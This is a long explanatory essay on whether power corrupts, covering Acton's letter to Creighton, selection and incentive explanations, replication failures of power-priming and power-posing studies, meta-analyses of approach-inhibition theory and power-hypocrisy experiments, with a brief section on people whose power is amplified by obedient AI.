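# Does power corrupt? Evidence from experiments, officeholders and rulers, and what it implies for people amplified by AI

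## What it would mean for power to corrupt

Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian and a Liberal, wrote that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely" in a private letter of 5 April 1887. He was writing to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman who was working on a long history of the papacy. The sentence has become the usual summary of a much older worry, that having power over others makes people behave worse. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have since tested whether it does, in laboratories, in government offices and against the historical record. Their results do not all agree, partly because the sentence could be true in several different ways.

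First Things' *Power and corruption* recounts that Acton wrote a critical review of Creighton's history for a journal Creighton edited, and that Creighton printed it though he had objected to it in private. In the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, the two men argued about how historians should judge the dead. Creighton had treated the late medieval popes as fairly tolerant. Acton answered that popes from Innocent III onward had built a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and laws, and that a historian might as well call the French Terrorists tolerant. He refused to give "Pope and King" a favourable presumption that other men do not get. Any presumption, he wrote, should be against the powerful and grow with their power, because no court will try them and the historian has to judge them instead.

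So Acton offered the maxim to justify a rule about how to judge powerful people. He had no measurements of what office does to a person. In the next sentence of the letter, he wrote that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have only influence, and that authority corrupts them further. This combines two claims, that bad people become great and that greatness makes them worse. Creighton made another claim in his reply. He agreed that rulers mostly behave worse than the mass of men, but he saw them as "men like myself, sorely tempted by the possession of power", and constrained by the institutions they represented. The historian Herbert Butterfield, in a text carried by the online library Eliohs, later pointed out that if power corrupts whoever holds it, the maxim can be used to excuse a wicked pope about as well as to condemn him.

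### Power, status, accountability and corruption

Power is control over outcomes that matter to other people, who lack equal control in return. A landlord who can end a tenancy has power over a tenant with nowhere else to go, and much less over one who could move next door for the same rent. *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017) sorts definitions of power into three families: the ability to influence someone, control over outcomes that person values, and a role that a group recognises because it serves the group. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis) instead defines power as having the discretion and means to enforce one's will over others asymmetrically, partly because a charismatic leader can influence people without controlling anything they need. Defining power as control over outcomes is practical for research because an experimenter can assign that control, for example by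 letting one participant set another's pay.

Holding power also differs from feeling powerful. Teachers control much of what happens to their pupils, yet some feel helpless in front of a class. Guinote cites evidence that caregivers who feel helpless punish more.

Status is different from power. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *The Self-Reinforcing Nature of Social Hierarchy*, tie power to control over valued resources and status to respect from others. A retired judge may have high status but no power, while a clerk who processes visa applications may have power over applicants but little status. The difference seems to matter for how people behave. Sturm and Antonakis cite work by Steven Blader and Ya-Ru Chen in which status was associated with fairer treatment of others and power with less fair treatment, so a study that combines the two could easily find no association.

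Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability by three conditions. An actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If a minister takes questions every week from a parliament that cannot punish or remove anyone, the third condition is missing, and that condition probably accounts for much of accountability's effect.

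"Corruption" has a narrow sense and a wide one. Transparency International's *What is corruption?* gives the narrow sense, which is close to the legal one, as "the abuse of entrusted power for private gain". An older standard definition restricts it to public officials, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a bettor who bribes a boxer to throw a fight is also corrupting someone, though no public office is involved. In the wide sense, a person's conduct or character gets worse. Philp (1998), in *Corruption*, notes that classical writers connected corruption with a collapse of civic virtue and the eventual ruin of the state. Acton plainly meant the wide sense, since he wanted to condemn popes for burning heretics, not for taking bribes. Laboratory studies mostly measure corruption in the wide sense, as selfishness or unfairness, while studies of officials tend to count stolen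 money and broken rules, so results about one sense are only indirect evidence about the other.

### Four ways the sentence could be true

In a change effect, holding power alters a person's motives, attention or values. A nurse who for years knew which of her colleagues were struggling might no longer notice after two years as a ward manager drawing up the rota. To detect a change effect, a researcher would give power to people who had not asked for it, leave the penalties for bad conduct as they were, and check whether even the considerate ones got worse. If they stayed worse after giving the power up, that would be stronger evidence that power had changed them.

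Suppose a man who has always hated being contradicted, but hid it from every boss, starts a company and shouts at his staff. Power has a release effect here, because it lets him act on a motive he already had. If power works this way, people with different motives should behave more differently once they have it. Guinote describes an experiment by Serena Chen and colleagues, also described by Sturm and Antonakis, in which power made people who attend to others' needs act more generously and people who keep a tally of favours act more selfishly. People's attitude towards others was a moderator, which is psychologists' term for a condition that strengthens, weakens or reverses an effect. Because opposite effects can cancel out, a researcher who looked only at the average in such an experiment might conclude that power has no effect.

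It is hard to distinguish power changing people from power releasing what was already in them, since any change has to work on something already in the person. Guinote in effect holds both views, arguing that power changes people and that one of the main changes is that they pursue their existing goals with more energy. The workable test is whether a measurement taken before someone gets power predicts how they will use it.

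A selection effect occurs when people already inclined to misuse power are more likely to seek or win it, even if power changes nobody's behavior. The head of recruitment for New Zealand's police told the political scientist Brian Klaas that a badge and a gun draw a certain kind of applicant. Her force released comic recruitment videos called "Do You Care Enough to Be a Cop?" to attract people who would not normally want the job. Klaas writes in *Corruptible* that applications soared and police abuse fell, though this alone does not show that the videos caused the fall. If selection is at work, future officeholders differ from other people before they take office, and the difference disappears when posts are filled by lottery.

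The incentive effect is the most familiar of the four. The treasurer of a sports club files every receipt while another member checks the books. The checker moves away, and the treasurer starts borrowing from the cash box. The person and the post are the same, but the chance of getting caught has fallen. Seeing the treasurer's conduct worsen when the checking stops and improve when it resumes would confirm the effect. Historical cases are rarely this clear, although Leopold II comes close, because he was a constitutional king in Belgium and an unchecked ruler in the Congo at the same time.

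One biography is almost never enough to choose between these explanations. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* (2017) tells the story of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who sold sesame bread in Istanbul as a teenager, won a reputation abroad as a reformer, and later jailed hundreds of journalists, prosecutors and police officers. These facts fit all four explanations. Perhaps office changed him. Perhaps he had always wanted to rule this way and finally had the power to, or perhaps only a ruthless man could rise that far. He may also have had stronger reasons to cling to office once corruption charges surfaced in 2013, and fewer people able to stop him.

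### How far selection alone can go

Suppose 100 people might take office, and 10 of them would steal if they got in. If all 100 try equally hard, thieves will get 10% of the posts. If the 10 try harder, and each becomes three times as likely as an honest candidate to get a post, they will get 25% (30 / (30 + 90)). Thieves would then be two and a half times as common among officials as among the public, and someone comparing the two groups might well conclude that office had corrupted them, even though nobody had changed.

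If a share *p* of candidates would steal and each of them is *k* times as likely to get in as an honest candidate, thieves fill *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*) of the posts. When *p* is 10% and *k* is 3, that is 25%. If the same threefold edge applies at the next two promotions, the share rises to 50% and then 75%. If honest candidates have the threefold edge instead, thieves hold fewer than 4% of posts after the first selection.

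In practice, selection seems to run in both directions. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) found that students in India who cheated on a simple laboratory task were more likely to want government jobs. Cheating on the same task also predicted corrupt behaviour among serving civil servants. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2018) ran a similar test on law, economics and political science students in Copenhagen. The students won money for guessing dice rolls correctly, but they saw each roll before they reported their guess. No single lie could be proved, but an excess of correct guesses showed that some students were lying. Between 17% and 23% cheated almost every time. Students who ranked public administration among their top two job choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the rest.

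Klaas concludes from the two studies that good systems attract good people and rotten systems attract rotten ones. That may be right, but Barfort and colleagues point to pay. Their dishonest students cared more about money, and Danish government jobs pay relatively badly. They also mention a study in Indonesia that found no link in either direction. All of this evidence concerns students choosing careers, most of whom will never hold much power.

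Even how a role is presented affects who comes forward. Klaas describes a 2007 study in which researchers placed one advertisement for "a psychology study of prison life" and another for "a psychology study". The people who answered the prison advertisement scored much higher on abusive and power-hungry traits than those who answered the other. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describing power as a responsibility attracts different people from describing it as an opportunity.

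Klaas, quoted in The Leading Blog (2022), also warns that four things make the powerful look more corrupted than they are. Leaders sometimes have only bad options to choose from, which he calls the problem of dirty hands. People who stay in power get better at misconduct with practice. The powerful also have more chances to do harm than the rest of us, and more people are watching them. Creighton had offered Acton a version of the first defence, arguing that wrongdoing on behalf of an institution is still wrong, but not quite the same as wrongdoing for oneself.

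### Why the cause decides the remedy

If the problem is selection, the remedy is better vetting. If the problem is incentives, audits and penalties should work, and the officeholder's character matters less. If power itself changes people, neither remedy is enough, because people who were honest when they took office may not stay honest, and audits catch only the misconduct that someone thought to look for. The remaining remedy is to limit the power, through shorter terms, divided offices or fewer decisions that one person can make alone. If power releases motives that people already had, vetting would help only if it could detect those motives, which people without power have good reason to hide.

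A remedy for one cause of corruption can aggravate another. Higher pay may deter officials from corruption by giving them more to lose, but it can also change who applies. Barfort and colleagues asked students to choose between public and private jobs at different wages, and found that higher public pay would draw more of the dishonest students into government. David Hume's maxim was that constitution-makers should suppose every man a knave. Planning for that worst case avoids the need to identify which cause is at work.

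### How researchers tell the causes apart

The main tool is random assignment. Chance decides which participants get power, so the two groups start out alike on average, including in honesty, and selection cannot explain a later difference between them. Sturm and Antonakis stress that comparisons of real managers with their subordinates don't rule out selection, since corruptible people may have sought the manager's job. They criticize many experiments almost as strongly. A common method, power priming, briefly makes participants feel powerful, usually by having them write about a time they had power over someone. Participants may guess the study's purpose and act the way they think a powerful person would.

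Researchers can't assign people to be president, but they can estimate the effect of power from a natural experiment, a real event that changes one condition in a way close to random. Elections sometimes come close to this. Klaas cites a comparison of presidents and prime ministers with the candidates they defeated, in which the winners died 4.4 years earlier on average. Both groups wanted the job, so ambition alone can't explain the gap. The comparison would be better if it used only very close races, where the winner is decided by luck.

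Effect size expresses how big a difference is. The usual measure, Cohen's *d*, is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individuals vary. Suppose people in a game keep $5.00 for themselves on average, with a standard deviation of $2.00, and people given power keep $5.40. Then *d* is 0.2, which researchers usually call small. If the people given power kept $6.60, *d* would be 0.8, which is usually called large. Even then, if the data were bell-shaped, about one in five of the people without power would keep more than the average person with it.

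Replication means running a study again on new people to see whether it gives the same result. A small study can produce a striking difference by luck, and because journals have tended to favour striking differences, first estimates are often too high. A replication can also fail by chance, so large replications deserve more weight than small ones, whether or not they find the original effect.

### People amplified by AI

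People now ask Acton's question about individuals whose ability to act, plan or command grows greatly because AI systems follow their instructions. Creighton's side of the correspondence better explains why. He told Acton that what powerful men do depends on "the effective force behind them", and that there is generally a point below which they cannot sink with impunity. Kings needed soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, any of whom could refuse, leak or desert. Someone with obedient AI systems needs fewer such people, and with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, might need none. Choosing that person carefully would not be enough if fear of refusal kept past rulers in check, because an otherwise decent person could behave badly without that fear. It would also not be enough if power itself does the damage.

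## Empathy and risk-taking in people reminded of power

Psychologists who think that power itself changes people have mostly worked from the approach-inhibition theory of power, which Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed in 2003. The theory begins with the different circumstances of powerful and powerless people. Powerful people have more money, comfort and praise within reach, and fewer people can get in their way. Powerless people have less of these things and more to fear, because a boss or landlord in a bad mood can do them harm.

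The theory connects these circumstances to two systems that psychologists believe regulate behaviour in humans and other animals. The approach system drives the pursuit of rewards, such as food, sex and safety. Punishment, uncertainty and threats activate the inhibition system, which makes an animal stop, look around and hold back. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson argued that a life full of rewards keeps the approach system active, while a life full of threats keeps the inhibition system active. They predicted that people who gain power will feel better, pay more attention to possible gains, judge people and situations faster and with less checking, and act with less restraint. They predicted the opposite changes in people who lose power.

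A waiter might often want to snap at slow colleagues but keep quiet because he is watching the manager's face. If he then becomes manager, he might think mainly about the evening's takings, care little how anyone reacts, and snap. Under the theory, this is both a change effect, because his attention has moved, and a release effect, because he already wanted to snap. Keltner and colleagues also predicted that powerful people would treat others more as means to their own ends and behave inappropriately more often. They expected these effects to weaken when the powerful have to answer for their conduct or might lose their position.

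The theory doesn't imply that powerful people become worse overall. A manager with less to fear might also stand up to a customer who insults the staff. To support Acton's claim, we would also want evidence that power takes away something that normally keeps people decent. The obvious candidate is the habit of considering other people's points of view.

### The letter E and the sarcastic e-mail

*From Power to Action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) introduced the recall task, now probably the most common form of power priming. Researchers randomly assign participants to write about a time when they had power over someone else or a time when someone else had power over them. Participants who wrote about having power were more likely to do something about an annoying fan in the room. Writing about having power also made people more likely to act in a social dilemma, a game in which private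 gain conflicts with the good of the group, whether the action helped or harmed the group.

In 2006 Galinsky, Magee, Ena Inesi and Gruenfeld used the recall task to study perspective-taking, or working out what another person sees, knows or feels. In their best-known experiment, 57 students wrote one of the two essays and then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. They could draw it so that someone facing them could read it, or so that it read correctly from their own point of view and looked backwards to everyone else. Of the students who had written about having power, 33% drew the backwards letter, compared with 12% of those who had written about lacking it. The gap is large, but it rests on only about a dozen backwards letters.

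Another of the experiments tested whether people remember that others don't know what they know. Forty-two students wrote an essay about either having power or lacking it, did two unrelated tasks and then read a story. In the story, the reader and a colleague have a bad evening at a fancy restaurant recommended by the colleague's friend, and the colleague e-mails the friend that the place was "marvelous, just marvelous". The reader knows that this is sarcasm, but the friend has no way of knowing. The students rated how sincere the friend would think the message was, with higher numbers meaning more sincere. Those who had written about having power gave an average of 3.74, and those who had written about lacking it gave 4.84. The first group seem to have been more prone to forget that the friend had missed the dinner. The difference is a Cohen's *d* of 0.77, close to what researchers usually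 call large.

Galinsky and colleagues ran a second version of this experiment and got a similar result. They also found that participants who had written about power made more mistakes than a neutral group when naming the emotions on other people's faces. People who generally feel powerful also scored lower on a questionnaire about perspective-taking, but this result could have several explanations because the researchers didn't assign those people their sense of power.

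Even if all these results were solid, they would not show that power leads to bad conduct. Drawing a letter backwards harms nobody, and a good swindler has to be excellent at guessing what the victim knows. Poor perspective-taking more plausibly causes neglect than cruelty. For example, a new restaurant manager might forget that the kitchen porter's last bus leaves at eleven and keep him until half past.

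### Larger samples

In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) reran ten well-known psychology experiments with students at 20 North American institutions and, for most of the ten, with people recruited online. Their main aim was to learn whether results change over a semester. The ten included the sarcastic e-mail experiment but not the letter E experiment. They got materials and advice from the original researchers where they could. Among 2,969 participants, people who wrote about having power gave an average rating of 3.75, and people who wrote about lacking it gave 3.80. The difference was *d* = 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true values that fit the data) from -0.04 to 0.10.

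The original estimate of 0.77 had an interval from 0.12 to 1.41, which does not overlap with the new one. The old interval is wide because the study was small, and that probably led it to overstate the effect. With 42 people in two equal groups, a difference is statistically significant only if *d* is above about 0.62, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty. If the true effect were 0.2, a study of this size would find a significant difference in about one attempt out of ten, and whenever it did, it would overstate the effect at least threefold.

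People who wrote about having power gave almost the same average rating in the original study (3.74) as in the rerun (3.75), while the low-power group's average fell from 4.84 to 3.80. This comparison is weak evidence because the samples and years differ, but it suggests that the 2006 result came more from an unusually thoughtful low-power group than from any failing among students who remembered having power.

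The participants in the rerun did up to ten experiments in about half an hour, so the other tasks may have wiped out the essay's influence. But the 2006 students also did other tasks between the essay and the story, and the participants in the rerun paid enough attention to show a clear Stroop effect (*d* = 0.88), the delay in naming the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the Stroop effect is famously hard to remove and an essay's influence might be easy to disturb. Still, if half an hour of other tasks can wipe out the effect of remembering power, that effect is unlikely to last through a morning of office work.

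Other researchers reran the letter E test in 2017 and also failed to reproduce the original result. They reported an odds ratio of 0.85, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, and 1 means no difference. The 2006 percentages correspond to an odds ratio of about 3.6, and the new interval excludes an effect that large whichever group is the baseline. Neither rerun included the test with faces, so the evidence that a reminder of power makes people worse at reading emotions still depends on the original experiment.

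Joris Lammers, who had used power priming with Diederik Stapel and Galinsky in a 2010 study of hypocrisy, has defended the recall task. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) argued in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that the task works only when the memory comes easily. This is plausible, because people who struggle to remember having power over someone may well conclude that they have never had much.

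The defence can explain a weaker effect in some samples, but it does not easily explain a result as close to zero as the one in *Many Labs 3*. If the effect were 0.77 among people who remembered easily and zero among everyone else, even an average effect of 0.10, the top of the new interval, would mean that only about one participant in eight had remembered easily. The defence could still hold if struggling to remember makes people feel less powerful than before, because the effects in the two groups could then cancel out. Ebersole and colleagues found that the effect did not depend on how much people had written, but essay length is only a rough sign of how easily they remembered.

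Accepting the defence also brings back selection, which random assignment was supposed to remove. People who easily remember having power over others have probably had it often, so if a researcher counts only those participants, the groups no longer differ by chance alone. To avoid this, an experimenter would have to make remembering easy for some people and hard for others at random.

### Powerful compared with whom?

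Comparing people who remember having power with people who remember lacking it cannot show which group changed unless there is also a neutral group. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 published studies and found that 64.4% compared high power with low power and had no neutral group. Only 17.0% had all three groups. Nearly all of the rest compared high power with a neutral group, and three compared only low power with a neutral group.

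Researchers still tended to attribute the difference to high power. In the studies without a neutral group, 52.5% of the discussions did so, and 6.2% attributed it to low power. Some of these interpretations must be right. But if researchers attribute most differences to high power without the data to do so, their studies will look like strong evidence that power corrupts, even if many of the differences arose because powerlessness made people cautious, watchful and polite.

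The answer to Acton's question depends heavily on which group changed. If neutral and powerful people are equally inconsiderate, and powerless people are especially considerate out of fear, then gaining power only returns people to their normal behaviour. Ending their powerlessness would make them just as inconsiderate as giving them power over others.

Approach-inhibition theory encourages this confusion because it puts power and powerlessness at opposite ends of a single scale. Schaerer and colleagues point out that neuroscientists treat approach and inhibition as separate structures, so activating one need not quiet the other. They tested the single scale in two experiments that included a neutral group. Consistent with a single scale, people with little power took less action. Contrary to it, they objectified others, meaning they valued them for their usefulness, as much as people with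 a lot of power did.

Their explanation is that people in unequal relationships mostly want something from each other. An employer sees a source of labour and an employee sees a source of income, while two colleagues of equal rank have more room to care about each other without wanting anything in return. On this account, some of the coldness that people blame on power comes from the inequality between two people and affects both of them, so a kinder boss would not remove it. The consequences still differ, because a boss who sees an employee only as labour has much more power to act on that view than an employee who sees the boss only as income.

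### Optimism about risk

Power could lead to bad conduct by making people underestimate danger, as well as by reducing their empathy. Powerful people may break rules simply because they don't expect to be caught. Suppose an official can take a bribe of $800 and faces a fine of $10,000 if caught. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine is $1,000, and the bribe isn't worth it. If power leads the official to put the chance at 5%, the expected fine falls to $500 and the bribe looks profitable, even though the official is no less honest than before.

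Anderson and Galinsky (2006), in *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking*, reported five studies that support the first step in this reasoning. People who generally felt powerful were more optimistic about risks, and so were people primed with power. In another study, the researchers primed participants with the idea of power without their noticing, then asked them to choose between safer and riskier options. The priming made participants more willing to gamble, in addition to the usual tendency to gamble more to avoid losses than to make gains. In the remaining studies, primed participants were more inclined towards unprotected sex, and people with a stronger sense of power revealed more of their own interests to the other side in a negotiation. Optimism about the risks accounted for the link between power and risk-taking.

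Two of the five studies measured how powerful people already felt, and optimists may simply feel more powerful. The other three relied on priming. A press release carried by Newswise applied the findings to chief executives and heads of state, although the participants were students.

Risk-taking is also easy to fake, so participants who guess the purpose of a priming study can play along, which psychologists call a demand effect. In *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects*, Khademi, Schmid Mast and Zehnder (2021) tested how serious this problem is with 1,632 people online. Some participants did a priming task, and others received real control over resources, as in games where one player decides what another gets. Some also answered a manipulation check, a question about how powerful they felt. The study measured risk-taking with a questionnaire and with choices that put real money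 at stake. Both the priming and the manipulation check substantially raised the share of participants who worked out the study's purpose. The check's effect is a problem because researchers usually rely on it to show that a prime has worked.

### Power posing

The most famous claim about power and risk came from an experiment that used poses instead of memories. In *Power Posing* (2010), Carney, Cuddy and Yap asked 42 people to hold either expansive poses, such as leaning back with their feet on a desk, or cramped ones. They reported that the expansive poses made people feel more powerful and tolerate more risk, raised their testosterone, and lowered their cortisol, a stress hormone. To measure risk tolerance, they gave each person $2 and offered a double-or-nothing bet. Of the people in expansive poses, 86% took the bet, compared with 60% of the others. Cuddy later gave a very popular talk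 that encouraged viewers to try the poses themselves.

Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 people. According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, the poses again made people report feeling more powerful but did not change their behaviour or hormones. *Powerful Postures Do Not Lead to Risky Behaviors* reports a further test, in which powerful poses did not lead people to take more risks.

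In September 2016 Dana Carney, the lead author of the original study, announced that she no longer believed the effect was real. She explained that the team had checked the results while still collecting data, and had asked several questions about feeling powerful but kept only those that showed an effect. For the bet, the standard statistical test gave a probability of 0.052, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the team had reported a less common test that came out just below it. Researchers at the time often did such things without thinking of them as dishonest, but together these practices make a false result much more likely. Cuddy continued to defend the claim that the poses affect people's feelings.

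When a power prime has no effect on perspective-taking, the prime may not have made anyone feel powerful. Ranehill's result is more informative because people said they felt more powerful but still bet as before. Either the feeling was too weak to matter, or they told the experimenter what the pose seemed to call for, or feeling powerful for a few minutes does not make people take more risks.

### Feeling powerful and having power

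Most of this research concerns the sense of power, while Acton was worried about popes and kings who actually held it. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The Behavioral Theory of Approach-Inhibition of Power*, separated the two in a meta-analysis that pooled results from 154 papers, published in Chinese and English between 2003 and 2023. They classed rank or office as held power and questionnaires about feeling powerful as felt power. They also classed the recall task as felt power, because writing an essay gives participants no actual control.

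Felt power had a correlation of 0.23 with approach behaviour, and held power had one of 0.09, on a scale from -1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. These are roughly 0.5 and 0.2 in terms of Cohen's *d*. The two kinds of power had a correlation of only 0.42 with each other, so many people feel more or less powerful than their position would suggest.

Wei and Jiao favour an explanation of this difference that fits the theory. People may have to feel powerful before power changes how they act, so a manager who feels powerless would not act like a powerful person. But the difference could also come from the way the studies measure power. Many ask the same person how influential they feel and how often they speak up at work, and confident people will give high answers to both, whatever power does. Rank doesn't depend on how someone felt when filling in a questionnaire, so the smaller figure for held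 power is harder to inflate in this way. That figure still isn't a causal estimate, because bold people may get promoted more.

What people did with their sense of power is more relevant to corruption than how much they did. Wei and Jiao divided approach behaviour into a constructive kind, such as speaking up, innovating and sharing knowledge, and a harmful kind, such as cheating, aggression and serving oneself. Power had almost the same correlation with both, 0.21 for the constructive kind and 0.19 for the harmful one. Its correlation with helping and giving was only -0.07, and the interval just included zero. If the theory is right, power makes people do more of nearly everything, so an organisation that gave its staff more power could get both more whistleblowing and more embezzlement.

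| Type of behaviour | Examples | Correlation with power |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive approach | speaking up, innovation, cooperation | 0.21 |
| Harmful approach | dishonesty, aggression, self-serving conduct | 0.19 |
| Constructive inhibition | helping, donating, altruism | -0.07 |
| Harmful inhibition | silence, withdrawal, shirking | -0.24 |

Some of these categories are debatable. Cooperation is classed as approach and helping as inhibition, but either could easily be classed differently. Perspective-taking is classed as constructive approach behaviour, so finding more of it in powerful people would support the theory, even though the experiments with the letter E and the e-mail led psychologists to expect less of it. This much freedom in sorting behaviours can make a theory seem well confirmed. Four psychology researchers did the sorting and largely agreed, which shows that it was consistent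 but not that the theory required those categories.

The correlations also vary widely around these averages. For approach behaviour as a whole, Wei and Jiao estimated that the middle 80% of true correlations run from -0.14 to 0.51, so in some settings more power goes with less approach behaviour. Culture may explain part of this variation. The link between felt power and approach behaviour was stronger in countries with high power distance, where people accept unequal power more readily. On the index they used, the United States scores 40 and China 80, and a gap of that size goes with an increase of about 0.16 in the correlation. This could be because a sense of power affects behaviour more when others defer, or because researchers run their studies differently in different countries.

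For inhibition, the correlation with held power was small (0.09) and contrary to the theory, with people in higher positions slightly more likely to hold back or to attend to others. Only five papers bear on this, so it is weak evidence against the theory. The shortage of studies is still an uncomfortable gap in research on power, because much of what we want to know about people in real positions of power is whether they help others and hold back.

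### Why a well-supported theory can fail replications

In October 2025, Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis, *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, which pooled 1,712 results from 813 samples with 269,534 participants. They tested all of the theory's main predictions about attention, thinking, emotion and behaviour, and concluded that the theory is well supported. Power was more strongly associated with increased approach, such as feeling bold, than with reduced inhibition, such as no longer feeling afraid. It appeared to influence behaviour mostly through emotion and less through how people think.

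This result and the reruns mostly concern different things, so its quarter of a million participants don't necessarily outweigh the 2,969 who read about the restaurant. The rerun tested whether one short essay changes one kind of judgement about another person's knowledge. Sabey and colleagues asked whether power in general goes with good moods, attention to rewards and uninhibited behaviour. Someone could be happier and bolder for having power and still know that the friend missed the dinner. If power affects behaviour mainly through emotion, as Sabey and colleagues found, it isn't very surprising that the essay didn't change people's reasoning about an e-mail.

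They also describe their results as associations, and selection alone could produce some of these, since cheerful, assertive people probably rise faster in most organisations. More surveys of people already in their posts would measure such an association more precisely, but wouldn't show whether power causes it.

A separate problem is that selective publication can inflate the estimates from meta-analyses. Suppose that a hundred teams each study 42 people, that the true effect is 0.2, and that journals print only the significant results. About ten studies appear, nearly all with a *d* above 0.62. A meta-analysis of those ten would find a large effect, with a narrower confidence interval than any single study. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven, Eirik Strømland and Magnus Johannesson compared 15 meta-analyses in psychology with large replications of the same effects. The estimates from the meta-analyses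 were almost three times as large on average. When a meta-analysis and a large preregistered replication disagree, the replication is usually the better guide.

Researchers can look for signs of missing studies, although none of the methods is very reliable. Wei and Jiao included dissertations, which students have to finish whatever they find, and found that the results of small and large studies were largely scattered evenly around the average. They also calculated that it would take 8,620 unseen studies with no effect to make the overall link between power and approach behaviour disappear. This means only that the link is probably not zero, and far fewer missing studies could cut it in half. The link between power and less helping did not pass even this lenient test.

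So it is reasonable to believe that people who feel powerful are, on average, somewhat happier and bolder, and to doubt that writing about power for a few minutes makes anyone worse at understanding others. The evidence that power causes risk-taking is stronger than the evidence about understanding others but weaker than the evidence about happiness and boldness. Risk-taking fits the broader finding about boldness, but the individual experiments meant to show that power causes it are weak, and the best-known one is no longer credible.

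Tyler Sabey, who led the 2025 meta-analysis, compares power to caffeine. In the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), he says that power strengthens whatever would normally be there, including helping and speaking up as well as aggression and sexual harassment. He advises companies to carefully choose or train the people they give power to. His account is close to a pure release effect, and it makes the powerful person's existing motives the main concern. But the meta-analysis's pooled averages don't establish it, because they don't show what people were like before they got power.

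Researchers would also need to follow people for longer than most experiments last. A participant who remembers being captain of the school hockey team may feel powerful for only a few minutes, while a mayor may hold office for a decade. People get used to most kinds of good fortune, so a lift in mood that makes a new mayor bold in the first month may be gone by the second year. But a mayor who has taken risks for years without being punished has far more reason to become overconfident than a student doing a short writing exercise.

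## Hypocrisy and rule-breaking by the powerful

Boldness isn't necessarily bad, so evidence that powerful people break rules, or excuse in themselves what they condemn in others, would be closer to Acton's complaint. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010), by Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky, reported both. A year after it appeared, Stapel turned out to have invented data for dozens of other publications.

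Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky defined hypocrisy as holding other people to strict moral standards while following looser ones yourself. A man who pads his expenses, admits that it's wrong and expects no better of his colleagues is not a hypocrite in this sense. They expected power to make people hypocritical in two ways. People with power, such as judges, teachers and police officers, lay down rules for others, so feeling powerful might make people feel entitled to judge. Powerful people also have less reason to worry about disapproval, and that worry normally keeps self-interest in check. The sense of entitlement would be a change effect, while the weaker fear of disapproval would have a release effect, because the wish to cheat was already there.

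### Dice, speeding and a stolen bicycle

In Experiment 1, 61 Dutch students sat in closed cubicles and did the recall task, remembering a time when they either had power or lacked it. Half of each group then judged whether people may claim more travel expenses than they have paid. The other half rolled two ten-sided dice in private to decide how many lottery tickets they would get, from 0 to 99, with prizes of €100, €50 and €25. Honest rolls average about 50, so a much higher average suggests lying, as in the Copenhagen dice test.

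Students who had recalled having power condemned padded claims more than those who had recalled lacking it, though the p-value of 0.08 misses the usual cut-off of 0.05. In a separate task done by different students, those who had recalled having power reported more lottery tickets (p = 0.04). The main result was an interaction, meaning that power affected the two measures differently. It lowered acceptance of cheating but raised cheating itself (p = 0.009). Because no student did both tasks, and the tasks involved different offences, the experiment didn't show that any individual condemned cheating and also cheated. It found stricter judgments in one small group and more cheating in another.

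In Experiments 2 to 4, another 172 students rated how acceptable an offence would be, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (fully acceptable). Some imagined committing it themselves, and others imagined someone called Renee, Kim or Chris committing the same offence.

In Experiment 2, 42 students played prime ministers or civil servants in a simulated bureaucracy, where the prime ministers could direct the civil servants. They then rated speeding on a quiet road when late for an appointment. In Experiment 3, 88 students did the recall task and rated leaving spare-time wages off a tax return. In Experiment 4, 42 students did a word-search puzzle that primed the idea of power or powerlessness. They then rated keeping a stolen bicycle that the thief had abandoned, when the person keeping it needs a bicycle and can't afford one.

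| Offence | Group | Own offence | Someone else's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | High power | 7.63 | 6.33 | 1.30 |
| Speeding | Low power | 7.23 | 7.33 | -0.10 |
| Tax | High power | 7.57 | 6.63 | 0.94 |
| Tax | Low power | 6.84 | 7.70 | -0.86 |
| Stolen bicycle | High power | 4.43 | 2.93 | 1.50 |
| Stolen bicycle | Low power | 3.16 | 4.70 | -1.54 |

In all three experiments, high-power students judged the offence more leniently when it was their own. Low-power students judged their own offence more harshly in the tax and bicycle cases, which the researchers called "hypercrisy". In a fifth experiment, the usual pattern reversed when people recalled having power they thought they didn't deserve.

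Power affected how students judged others more than how they judged themselves. For the bicycle, the high-power group rated other people's conduct 1.77 points less acceptable than the low-power group did, and their own conduct 1.27 points more acceptable. The hypocrisy therefore seems to come more from harshness towards others than from self-indulgence, though both contribute. The experiments had no neutral group, and Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky suggested that people tend towards hypocrisy by default. If so, part of the gap could come from powerlessness making people unusually hard on themselves.

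### How strong the evidence is

Only the dice task measured what students did. The paper's evidence that power causes rule-breaking therefore comes from about 30 people, and dice are a noisy measure in groups that small. If two groups of 15 honest people rolled, their averages would differ by more than ten tickets about a third of the time.

Experiments 2 and 4, which used ratings, had only ten or eleven students for each combination of power and target. With groups that small, a difference between ratings of oneself and others is significant only if Cohen's *d* reaches almost 0.9, so these studies are as likely to overestimate effects as the original sarcastic e-mail experiment.

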